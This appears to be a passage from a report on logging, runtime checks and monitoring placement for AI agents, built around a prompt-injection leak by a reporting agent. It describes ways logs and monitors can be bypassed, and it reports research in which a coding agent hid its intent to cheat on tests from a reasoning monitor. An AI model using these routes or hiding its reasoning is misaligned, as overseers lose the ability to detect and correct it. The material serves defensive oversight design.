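The work closest to logging, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to connect those actions to a human's authorisation. It also asks how to set the least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations but excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although an email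 agent may well encounter such agents. The intended result is a practice guide with examples built in NIST's laboratories.

In August, NIST still described the project's formal publications as plans. By the end of October it had published two posts, the August one on identity and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on design principles. In September NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens, the temporary credentials that much of this depends on. The joint guidance on control incidents followed in October and lists collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten practices. A company designing its agent logs in 2026 could therefore get sound advice on identity from NIST, but had to work out most of the logging itself.

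### Making changes to a log visible

Good fields and identities don't help if someone can quietly edit the trace afterwards. The company has an obvious motive to do so if the client whose deal leaked is threatening to sue. A common defence is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same one is impractical. For log entries e₁, e₂ and so on, the chain is:

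hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The third hash is computed from the third entry and the second hash, so it also depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose an employee changes span 3 of the reporting agent's trace from "Pending deal" to "Sales summary". An auditor recalculates the hashes and finds that the first two match but the third doesn't. If the employee also replaces the third hash, the fourth no longer matches.

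An operator who controls the whole log can get around this by changing span 3 and recalculating every hash after it, which takes a computer a fraction of a second and leaves a consistent chain. To make such changes detectable, the company can give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or the client. If the auditor received h₆ at 14:04, a rebuilt chain will end in a different value. The auditor doesn't need to see the trace, and the hash doesn't reveal its contents. The auditor's copy would also expose the deletion of span 6, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain that ends before the email.

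The log is protected only once its hash has left the company. If the company sends out one hash every midnight, it can change that afternoon's entries without detection until then.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent wrote a small program that contacted a mail server directly, and the logging software monitored only the official email tool, the email would be missing from the log but the chain would still be intact. The best check is an independent record. If the company's mail server shows 401 outgoing messages from the agent's machine and the traces show 400, at least one message is missing from the traces. Comparing the two records can also catch entries that were false when they were logged, which a hash chain can't detect.

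### AgentBound's signed receipts

AgentBound also tries to prove why the system allowed an action. Before each action, it checks the agent's permission, the owner's signed rules for the agent's behaviour (the "constitution"), and the receiving service's description of what the action does and whether it is reversible. Each check gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. AgentBound then produces a receipt containing the proposed action, the versions of the rules, the three verdicts and the outcome.

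In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permission covers the launch, but version 3 of the constitution requires a review. The receipt shows both judgements, the final decision to review, and a requirement for human approval. It doesn't show whether anyone gave that approval, so an investigator would need another record.

The agent's software signs the receipt with a private key, and AgentBound then signs both the receipt and that first signature. Any later change makes the signature check fail. An outside auditor can retrieve the exact rules the receipt refers to, apply them again to the recorded action, and confirm that they lead to the recorded verdict.

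This procedure repeats the rule decision without running the model again. For the leaked report, a receipt could prove that the permission and the rules allowed the email, but it could not show why the model chose that address. The result also depends on how the software described the action. If the description omitted that the agent had opened the deal file, every auditor who repeated the decision would get the same wrong answer.

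Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported any test results. They describe a benchmark that would measure, among other things, how many forbidden actions get through and how many receipts pass verification, but leave the findings to "a future release". Their guarantees assume that the signing keys stay secret, that receipts reach a log nobody can rewrite, and that every action goes through AgentBound, and they acknowledge that the system does not cover actions that take another route. Their conclusion that receipts replace trust with "absolute verification" is therefore too strong, because an auditor would still have to trust the operator to meet all three conditions.

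### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Cheng and colleagues want the trace to include it. If the reporting agent's model had written "The price list gives a contact for finished reports, so I will send it there", the investigator might take that as the missing explanation and end the investigation.

However, training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a coding agent when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its tests. The agent learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. Someone who monitored only the agent's reasoning could wrongly conclude that it had mostly stopped cheating.

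Even without such a penalty, a model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are long out of date and the task was artificial, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to a current agent.

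Suppose the planted text is equally likely to have caused the email or not. Suppose also that the model's reasoning mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it is present, and never when it is absent. If the reasoning doesn't mention the planted text, the probability that the text caused the email falls only from 50% to about 43%, so the omission is weak evidence that the text wasn't the cause. An explicit mention is much stronger evidence that it was, and the investigator can check the mention against the stored web page.

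### Running the agent again

Repeating the run is another way to find out why the agent sent the email, but a run that uses a language model can rarely be reproduced exactly. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, a number that controls the random choices in a model's output, but they describe requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result. By then, the attacker may also have removed the planted text, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. A careless rerun could also send the report again.

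A safer method is to give the same model the stored inputs and intercept its requests to use tools. The investigator could do this 100 times with the price list as the agent saw it and 100 times without the suspicious sentence. If the model tries to send the email in 70 runs with the sentence and two without it, the sentence clearly makes the email more likely. This evidence doesn't rely on the model's explanation of itself, but it only shows a tendency. The original run could have been one of the rare ones in which the model would have sent the email without the sentence.

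### The volume and privacy cost of full logs

This kind of test needs everything the model read, which can take up a lot of space. Each step's input repeats the history so far. If a run has 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), storing the full input every time takes about 500 million tokens, while storing only the additions takes one million. Storing only the additions works as long as the trace also shows when the software shortened the history, because the text it cut was no longer in the model's input.

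Companies often save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is fine for measuring how fast a system runs, but much less useful for explaining one incident. In the earlier example, 20 of the reporting agent's 1,000 runs broke the policy, and a random 10% sample would contain two of them on average. The company could instead keep the trace of every run that opened a restricted file or contacted an outsider, provided it decides after the run has finished.

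Privacy is the harder problem, because who can read a trace matters more as the trace becomes more complete. A full trace of the leak contains the customer records, the deal file and the email, so the company has created a second copy of everything it was trying to protect. NIST adds that keys and access tokens often end up unprotected in logs. Anyone who finds one may be able to act as the agent, which makes the log less reliable as evidence of who did what.

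One compromise is to store sensitive contents separately, under tighter access, and put only their hashes in the trace. The chain then includes only the deal file's hash, so the company can later delete the stored copy of the file without breaking the chain. If the contents are short or predictable, such as a salary, the company should add a random secret to them before hashing. Otherwise, someone could hash every plausible figure until one matched.

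The company still has to decide how long to keep the contents, subject to any legal minimum. Once it deletes them, the trace can still prove that the agent read a particular file and sent a particular message, but nobody can search the contents for the address or rerun the test.

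## How can safeguards stop an agent's action before it takes effect?

A trace can show how the report leaked, but only after the deal information has reached a stranger. To prevent the leak, software has to examine the email after the model requests it and before the email tool sends it. There is always a point between the request and the sending, because the model only writes requests and ordinary software carries them out.

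### One email through a check

Suppose the reporting agent's model requests an email to an outside address, with the report attached. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) divides the check into three steps: extract, evaluate and apply. First, the software intercepts the request and reduces it to a standard form listing the actor, the action and its target. Second, a separate program compares this with the organisation's rules. Third, the software either passes the request to the email tool or returns a refusal to the agent. The language model takes no part in the decision, so the program would still block a forbidden email if text planted in a web page led the model to request one.

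Besides allowing or denying the email, the software can pause the run until some condition holds, or escalate the decision to a person. A denial doesn't have to end the run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent receives a refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

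The program that checks actions might itself crash, take too long to answer, or find no rule for the action. AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, denies the action in each of these cases. If failures let actions through, an attacker could get the email sent by crashing the program. But denial by default also means that an hour's outage stops every legitimate report for an hour.

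### Fixed rules: AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions, and an enforcement, which applies if all the conditions hold. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may know other people called Bob, so the rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member.

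A rule for the reporting agent in the same notation could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_outside_email
trigger SendEmail
check
    is_outside_address
    has_opened_restricted_file
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A programmer writes each condition as a short function. The first compares the address with the company's own. The second searches the run so far for a restricted file, which makes the rule a path rule of the kind Kaptein and colleagues describe. Instead of asking the user, the rule could stop the agent, carry out a substitute action, or have the model reconsider.

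Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 dangerous coding tasks in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online, and report that it stopped over 90% of unsafe runs. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. In two categories, with 58 attempts between them, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the task called for, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged attempts and let 58 of the 333 go ahead as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

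Another test used an agent that controls a household robot. One rule stops it from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, and that rule alone prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. With all the rules on, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks and 54% of the safe ones, compared with 59% of the safe ones without them. Evaluating the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

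These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test. The experiments show that the language can express such rules, but they provide little evidence of protection against dangers that nobody has thought of. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model now long out of date, caught 87% of the risky code, but some had mistakes. When told to prevent harmful pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rules for protecting sensitive files covered only the files in its examples.

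### Rules about deadlines and duties

Some rules require an event to happen within a certain time. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) handles these with finite-state machines, which track the stage that a sequence of events has reached. In its rule for bank transfers, the machine starts idle. A transfer request moves it to "pending approval", and a manager then has 60 seconds to approve. If the manager doesn't, the system registers a violation and escalates it. Similar rules can limit how often an agent uses a tool or revises its plan.

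The transfer rule prevents an unauthorised payment only if the software holds the money during those 60 seconds. If the payment goes out at once, the system will detect the missing approval a minute after the money has gone. In tests across 1,033 artificial scenarios, MI9 similarly detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools with a rule engine blocked 11.6% and 2%.

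Even these figures need caution, because language models generated the scenarios and logs and also graded the results. The reported false positive rate, about 0.01%, is the share of detections that were wrong. A company would want to know the share of harmless actions that the system flags, which could be much higher.

When MI9 finds a problem, it can respond at four levels. At the first, it watches the agent more closely and requires approval for high-risk decisions. At the second, it lets the agent finish its current task but not plan another. At the third, it withdraws some tools or replaces them with read-only versions. At the fourth, it moves the agent to an environment where tools return realistic but fake results, so the reporting agent's emails would appear to be sent but would never leave the company.

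Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Barclays, prefer these steps to switching an agent off, because a trading agent that stops halfway may expose the bank to losses. They also accept that MI9 will miss a violation if the record of an event arrives too late, because they think wrongly halting legitimate work often does more harm. AgenticRei does nearly the opposite and denies actions by default, which makes sense for an email that can wait, but less sense for the second half of a trade.

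AgenticRei deals with duties that follow from a permission. Its most complete example is a payments agent, whose rules are roughly these:

- Prohibition: the agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
- Permission: it may make one if it presents an approval from the treasury. This permission overrides the prohibition.
- Obligation: after such a payment, it must file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days.
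- Dispensation: it doesn't have to file the report if the other party is legally exempt.

The system forbids any action without a permission. The example printed by Joshi and colleagues has no permission for ordinary small payments, so the system would block those too until someone added one. Such an omission is at least easy to notice, because the agent's owners will soon complain.

Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions because software can block a payment but can't block a failure to file a report. AgenticRei therefore records the obligation to file before it returns the result of the payment, and alerts someone if the report isn't filed by the deadline. In testing, each decision took under 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues measured only speed, not how many violations the system would catch or how much legitimate work it would block. The prototype also only simulates checking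 the signature on an approval, so its ability to reject a forged signature is untested.

### Limits that tighten during use

The rules so far stay the same until a person edits them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate whose limits respond to the agent's behaviour. Their principle is to allow an action x only if:

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

S(x) is an estimate of the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on the available evidence. B̂(x) is an estimated upper limit on the risk that the system can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. The hidden risk has three parts:

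B̂(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

Uncertainty, U(x), grows when the agent's recent mix of actions drifts from its usual mix. Structural bias, SB(x), grows when the system blocks one group of customers more often than everyone else. The reality gap, RG(x), covers the risk from actions that seem harmless one at a time but form a dangerous pattern together.

In the main example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, because transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval. The drift measure reaches only 0.002, against a limit of 0.085. A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer. This rule covers sequences of at least three transfers to one destination that are each below the $5,000 threshold but together exceed it. The third transfer already meets these conditions, yet four transfers go through, worth $19,200. The rule is also fixed, so the example does little to support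 the adaptive part of the system.

In a second example, RiskGate does adapt. A loan agent gradually starts to reject one group more often, and RiskGate tightens its limits after 300 applications, about 108 applications before a standard statistical test would have raised an alarm. However, Marín and Chaudhary chose the numbers in both examples themselves, and they report no measured error rates.

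RiskGate's automatic controller can only tighten limits, and a person has to approve loosening them directly. Marín and Chaudhary argue that blocking too much does harm that can be undone, whereas blocking too little can cause permanent harm. This is plausible for fraud, but blocking a medical authorisation can cause permanent harm too. Their design also isn't fully consistent with the argument, because the component that learns where to set the drift limit loses two points for a false alarm and only one for a missed problem, which encourages it to miss problems.

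The approach also relies on several strong assumptions. It assumes that the three kinds of hidden risk cover the failures that matter, which Marín and Chaudhary call a conjecture. It also assumes that the agent's past behaviour is a good standard, but if the reporting agent has leaked information every quarter since it was installed, another leak will look normal. The learning component assumes that conditions stay stable between occasional changes and that someone establishes whether each block was correct within a predictable time. The drift measure counts which tools the agent uses but ignores the amounts and recipients, so it would not detect an attacker who changed only the address on the reporting agent's usual email.

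### A second model as the checker

Whether the user wanted an action is hard to capture in a fixed rule. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on one laptop, or also those on the server that colleagues use, and the command is a deletion in both cases. Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent uses a classifier to make this judgement. The classifier is a second model that reviews the agent's actions and replaces most requests for the user's approval.

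Most actions never reach the classifier because the software automatically allows file edits inside the project and tools that only read or search. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes through up to two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

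The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions. If this classifier checked the reporting agent, it would receive the manager's request, the call to open the deal file and the call to send the email. It would not receive the text of the price list, so an instruction planted there couldn't influence it directly, but it also couldn't determine where the email address came from.

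Anthropic measured the following error rates:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% miss rate for these actions is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

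Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from after the company strengthened the classifier. Each of the study's 1,053 coding sessions contained one planted dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while participants approving commands by hand caught 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work they were doing may explain some of this gap.

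Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without any check. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of what a checking model can add. OpenAI's equivalent feature reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19% to about 6%, and OpenAI has since updated the feature.

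A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so an auditor can repeat the decision. A model handles vague requests and unfamiliar commands better, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Most organisations will therefore want both. A company could use a fixed rule to block any outside email after the agent opens the deal file, and a model to judge whether the remaining emails fit what the manager asked for.

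### Actions that nobody can undo

Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check partly because programmers can review the changes later and restore an earlier version if an edit is wrong. But the company can't retrieve the reporting agent's email once the recipient's server has accepted it. An irreversible action needs a check before it happens, and starting the check earlier leaves more time to do it carefully.

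*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes permission gates and mechanisms for reversing an action among the standard safeguards for agents. Engineers have several such techniques, which would have helped to different degrees in the case of the leaked report.

A rate limit restricts how often an agent can do something. If the company allowed five outside emails an hour, an agent that malfunctioned overnight could send dozens instead of thousands. The limit would not have prevented the leak, which took only one email.

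A circuit breaker stops the agent after signs of trouble and keeps it stopped until someone resets it. Anthropic's limit of three refusals in a row works this way. Similarly, RiskGate returns to conservative fixed limits if its own learning component becomes unstable. A circuit breaker is most useful against repeated attempts. It would not have reacted to the reporting agent, whose only suspicious action succeeded the first time.

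Staged execution separates preparing an action from completing it. The company could hold outside emails in an outbox for ten minutes, or have the agent make database changes on a copy first. This gives a slower check time to finish before the action becomes irreversible. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand machine environments and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Of the techniques here, staged execution would have given the company the best chance of stopping the leak.

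Rollback means restoring the state before the action, which works only on things the company controls and has a copy of. A company can restore a deleted customer record from a backup, but it can't undo sending an email to a stranger by asking them to delete it. Even within the company's own systems, a copy may not exist. Auto mode therefore gives the classifier the current state of the files before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, so that the classifier can check whether there are any.

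The protected hardware that keeps salaries from Terminal 3's payroll agent also enforces the human resources director's limits. This makes it much harder for an attacker to disable the limits by taking over the ordinary software around the agent. The hardware doesn't protect against wrong limits, because it enforces whatever limits the director sets.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a check catches 95% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. With auto mode's early error rates, the check would catch 83 harmful actions and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so 2% of its alarms would be real.

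One remedy is to sort actions into risk tiers. Suppose 900,000 of the actions are searches and reversible edits, including 20 of the harmful ones. The company lets all 900,000 through and runs the check only on the other 100,000.

Another remedy is to send every flagged action to a second, slower check. The calculation below uses figures from auto mode's second stage, which dismissed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 90% of its correct ones.

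| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on everything | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One check on the risky tier | 76 | 999 | 7% |
| Two checks on everything | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Two checks on the risky tier | 68 | 50 | 58% |

Each remedy lets more harmful actions through, and with both in place the number rises from five to 32. Twenty of these are in the low-risk tier, where the company can probably find and reverse them later if it sorted the actions correctly. The second check also helps less when it is similar to the first. If two models misread the same command for the same reason, the second will approve many of the first one's mistakes.

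The burden of false alarms depends on how each alarm is handled. If a person spends two minutes on every alarm, a single check on every action requires about 336 hours of review and finds 95 harmful actions, while two checks on the risky tier require about four hours and find 68. If the agent instead receives a refusal and tries another way, even 9,999 false alarms in a million actions may matter little.

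It is hard to judge a check by how often it blocks something, because even rare false alarms add up over many actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if a typical session contained 25 checked actions, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions even if the agents never did anything wrong.

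## Where should monitoring sit, and who should see what it records?

A monitor can use only the information that reaches it. Anthropic's classifier, for example, doesn't receive the web pages that an agent reads, and a monitor placed elsewhere would miss different information. The company using the agent can put a monitor inside the agent's code, in the software that runs the agent, or at a gateway, a control point outside the agent that its calls to tools and other systems must pass through. It can also monitor the operating system and the network. The model's developer can monitor requests to the model, and an outside auditor can examine the records afterwards.

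### Six places to watch the reporting agent

| Place | Information available | Ways around it | Missing context | Delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | Everything the agent's program handles, including the web page and the draft email | Its programmers can remove the check, and so may an agent that can edit its own code | What other agents have done | Very short | Data stays where it is |
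| Software that runs the agent | The model's full input, its output and every tool request | The owner can change the settings; the agent can run a program that contacts other systems directly | What happens inside each tool | Very short | Data stays on the machine unless someone exports it |
| Gateway | Calls from many agents, with recipients and attachments | Tools on the agent's own machine, direct connections, and agents that nobody connected to the gateway | The model's input, unless other software sends it | An extra network trip; an outage can stop all work | One system handles many departments' data |
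| Operating system or network | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Hard for an agent without administrator rights, easy for the administrator | The purpose of an action, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic | Short | Also captures what people do on the same machine |
| Developer's interface | Text sent to the model, and its replies | The owner can switch to another model | The company's file labels and permissions, and what the tools really did | Short | A second company handles the data |
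| Outside auditor | Whatever the company provides | The company can withhold or redact records | Anything that nobody recorded | Days to months, too late to block anything | Outsiders read confidential records |

To stop the leak, a check must detect that the agent has opened the deal file and that the email is going outside the company, and it must block the email before the email tool sends it. The software that runs the agent can do this. A gateway can do it only if the file request also passes through it. If the agent reads the file from a shared drive and uses the gateway only for email, a gateway rule about restricted files will never take effect. The operating system could record that the agent opened the file, but the email would leave over an encrypted connection, so a network monitor would normally show only which mail server the agent contacted.

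A company therefore gains more from two monitors that miss different events than from two in the same place. This is why comparing the mail server's message count with the count in the traces works.

### Inside the agent or outside it

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that checks inside the agent's own process are the most common kind and structurally the weakest. The team that builds the agent also maintains the check and releases both together, under the same deadline. If the reporting agent is late and its email check keeps failing, the programmer who has to deliver the agent can delete the check. A client who suspects a leak also has little reason to believe a record that the agent's own program produced.

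Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds an external control system, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But they also say their product would be the wrong choice for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties and will never have to prove anything to an outsider. For such an agent, checks inside the process are simpler, faster and good enough. An agent that sorts a department's own files might meet these conditions, but the reporting agent does not, because it emails outsiders about confidential business.

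An external check also has to examine the right details. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an ordinary web service gateway has the same weakness as access control, because it allows or denies a service as a whole. A gateway for agents has to read the recipient and the attachment.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) examines the protocol for security weaknesses. In MCP, the host is the software between the model and its tools. It might be a desktop assistant or a programming tool, and it can ask the user or consult a policy before passing a request on. One host can connect to several tool servers at once, so the reporting agent's host would handle both the file request and the email request, while each server would receive only the request meant for it.

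This makes the host a good place for a check, but the check is often just a person clicking "approve". Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the main defence in MCP systems and often the only one. It is a weak defence, because people reviewing commands by hand in Anthropic's study caught few of the dangerous ones. Tool servers also supply the descriptions that the model reads, and a malicious server can alter its tools after the user has installed them, so the person may approve a tool that has changed.

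MCP messages to a remote tool travel over a network, but messages to a tool on the same machine can pass directly between two programs. A gateway elsewhere on the company's network never receives these local messages. A company that relies on a gateway must either require remote tools or also monitor the machines that run the agents.

Gateways also slow agents down. Oswal and Cadeddu's design adds a network trip, a policy decision and a write to storage before each action. Signing every log entry before the agent may act adds more delay, because each entry in a hash chain has to wait for the one before it. If a signature takes 20 milliseconds and 100 agents ask at once, the last agent waits two seconds. The system could instead decide immediately and sign shortly afterwards, but then someone could alter the entry unnoticed before it is signed. Oswal and Cadeddu rightly treat this choice as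 a matter of security as well as speed.

### What the developer and the deployer each know

The model needs the text of the deal file to write the report, so the developer's systems process the confidential information itself. They also process the price list, including any instruction planted in it. But the label marking the deal file as restricted is in the company's file system, and unless the company's software copies it into the prompt, the developer can't reliably tell this deal from one already in the newspapers. The developer also has no list of the company's consultants to check the recipient against.

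The deploying company has the label and the list, but it can't examine the model's internal workings or training. It also doesn't know what happens at other companies. If the same planted sentence misled the model at 50 of the developer's customers on one day, each customer would have one odd email, and only the developer could notice the pattern.

So the deployer should run the check that blocks the email, and the developer should look for attacks across customers and warn those affected. Neither can fully replace the other. Privacy terms may limit what the developer can do, because some business customers pay for a service that keeps no logs of their prompts. The developer can still scan those requests as they arrive and block an obvious attack, but it would have no logs to give someone investigating a month later.

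### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Much of this discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper examines three ways of getting this information.

An agent identifier lets others see that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a line in the header of a web request. It can also point to an "agent card", which might list the agent's user, developer, permitted tools and goals. If several people report that an agent is running a financial scam, and its transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can look up the card and ask the organisation running the agent to investigate it or shut it down. In the case of the leaked report, an honest recipient could have used an identifier to tell the right person about the mistake.

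The other two measures are real-time monitoring and activity logs. Customers who worry about confidentiality may prefer monitoring alone, because nobody has to keep their data, but monitoring catches only problems that someone can recognise at the time. If a hiring agent slightly favours one group, each of its decisions may look reasonable on its own, so the bias might show up only in several years of logs.

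Some problems also involve many agents. If competing shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, each shop's trace may look normal. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for prices that move together, which requires someone to combine information from all the shops.

Chan and colleagues survey options but test none of them, and they call for more research instead of immediate adoption. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) soon proposed that governments support standards for agent identifiers and the analysis of agent logs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software agents could be easier to observe than human ones, because engineers can make them record their activities automatically. But it argues that visibility is limited because agents act too fast and too often for traditional monitoring, and it describes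 current agents as black boxes.

The later work by OpenTelemetry and NIST helps most inside a single organisation. A shop or a bank would most want to identify agents that come from untrusted outsiders, but NIST's proposed project doesn't cover this.

### Agents that nobody registered

An identifier helps only if someone has given the agent one. Suppose a salesperson builds a copy of the reporting agent on a laptop and connects it to the customer database with a personal password. The copy doesn't use the gateway, has no identity of its own and leaves no trace in the company's system, so even perfect records of the company's official agents would omit it.

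Oswal and Cadeddu therefore put discovery first among the five functions they consider necessary. Each answers a question:

1. Discovery: does this agent exist, and does the company know about it?
2. Identity: which agent is it, provably?
3. Governance: may it take this action, decided before it does?
4. Attestation: what happened, in a form that an outsider can check?
5. Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

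Their argument for the order is that identity, governance and attestation all depend on the agent taking part. A system can only authenticate an agent that presents itself, approve or refuse a request that an agent submits, and record an action that passes through it. It can do none of this for an agent that never contacts it, and unapproved agents are the least likely to do so.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose finding such agents by scanning program code, lists of running software and network behaviour, then looking for useful disagreements between the results. An agent that exists in code but never runs is harmless, but a running program that holds a valid credential and matches no known code deserves attention. In the salesperson's case, the network records might show a laptop contacting a model provider every Friday, although the register lists no agent on it.

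They also want to discover unexpected actions by known agents. If an agent requests an action that nobody has defined, their system refuses it and adds the action to a list for the operator. A person usually stops after a refusal, but an agent may retry thousands of times, so the list has one row for each type of action rather than one for each attempt, which could fill the storage. The list keeps the names of the action's inputs (such as "recipient") but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store.

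The case for looking for unknown agents is convincing, but no evidence yet shows how well Oswal and Cadeddu's method would find them. The list of undefined actions works in their system, but the scan for unknown agents is only a software library that nothing runs. They report no measured results from their few private pilots.

They do report that one of their components, which was supposed to verify log entries, verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. It treated the absence of errors as a sign of health, but a disconnected component produces no errors. A company can guard against this by sending a forbidden test email every day and checking that the alarm goes off.

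### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Securities regulators have already had to decide who should control the checks on automated trading. Some brokers let customers' programs send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's own controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker with access to an exchange must check orders before they go out and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to have the wrong price or size. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so that customers can't switch them off.

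The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software activated old code, which kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders led to over four million trades.

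Knight did have monitoring. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades, raised no automatic alarms and relied on people to watch it. Knight had also set a limit for the account in which the positions built up, but hadn't connected that account to any control that would block further orders. As the losses grew, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

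For agents too, the check should sit at the last point before an action reaches the outside world, block as well as report, and add up actions across the whole firm. The person who wants the action to go through shouldn't be able to turn the check off. For the reporting agent, this suggests that the security team should run the email check, not the sales division. But giving an organisation control of a safeguard does little if nobody tests it. Knight had exclusive control of its checks, as the rule required, but the checks were bad.

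Other features of the rule have no equivalent for most agents. An order states a price and a quantity, so software can check it against a numerical limit, but no such calculation can show whether an email reveals a confidential deal. Exchanges take orders only from their members, so every customer has to go through a broker, whereas an agent can reach the outside world through hundreds of services. A broker can also lose money on orders sent in its name, while an email provider loses nothing when a customer's agent leaks a file. Payments are the closest match, because they have amounts and must pass through a regulated institution. A bank could set its own limits on payments by customers' agents and prevent customers from disabling those limits.

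### Agents on private machines

Anyone with suitable hardware can download some models and run an agent without a developer's service, so the developer doesn't receive the prompts. If the company in the example did this with the reporting agent, it would lose the developer's view of attacks on other customers, but it would keep every monitor on its own machines. The harder case is a person who runs an agent privately because they don't want anyone to watch it.

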